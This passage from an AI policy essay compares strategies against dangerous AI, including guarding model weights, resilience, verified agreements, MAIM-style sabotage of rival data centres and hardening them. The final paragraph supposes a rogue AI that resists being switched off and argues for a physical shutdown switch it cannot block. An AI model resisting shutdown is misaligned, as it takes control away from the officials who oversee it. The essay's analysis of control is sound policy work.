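Guarding model weights also helps against both threats and can be done without anyone's permission, so it is too strong to say that resilience is uniquely helpful. The current gap between level 3 and level 5 suggests that spending more on guarding weights would achieve a lot. A verified agreement would probably do more than either resilience or guarding weights if a rival accepted it and kept to it. Resilience differs in that it can still help after the other policies have failed, including when the dangerous AI came from another country or from a model that anyone can download.

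Several of the policies work better together. Guarding model weights helps a country keep its lead, which makes slowing down less risky, and slowing down gives utilities time to finish their repairs. Alignment research can both lower and raise the value of resilience. If it halves the chance of a rogue AI, a defence against one prevents half as much harm on average. But if it also supplies trustworthy AI that makes the defence twice as effective, the average harm prevented is the same as before.

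Other combinations work badly. MAIM depends on data centres that a rival can sabotage, while Mazarr's plan for resilience would hide, disperse and harden them. Hardening would protect a country's AI from a first strike, but it could also make a rogue AI inside harder to switch off. A government that fortifies its data centres should therefore build in a physical shutdown switch that its own officials can reach and the AI can't block.
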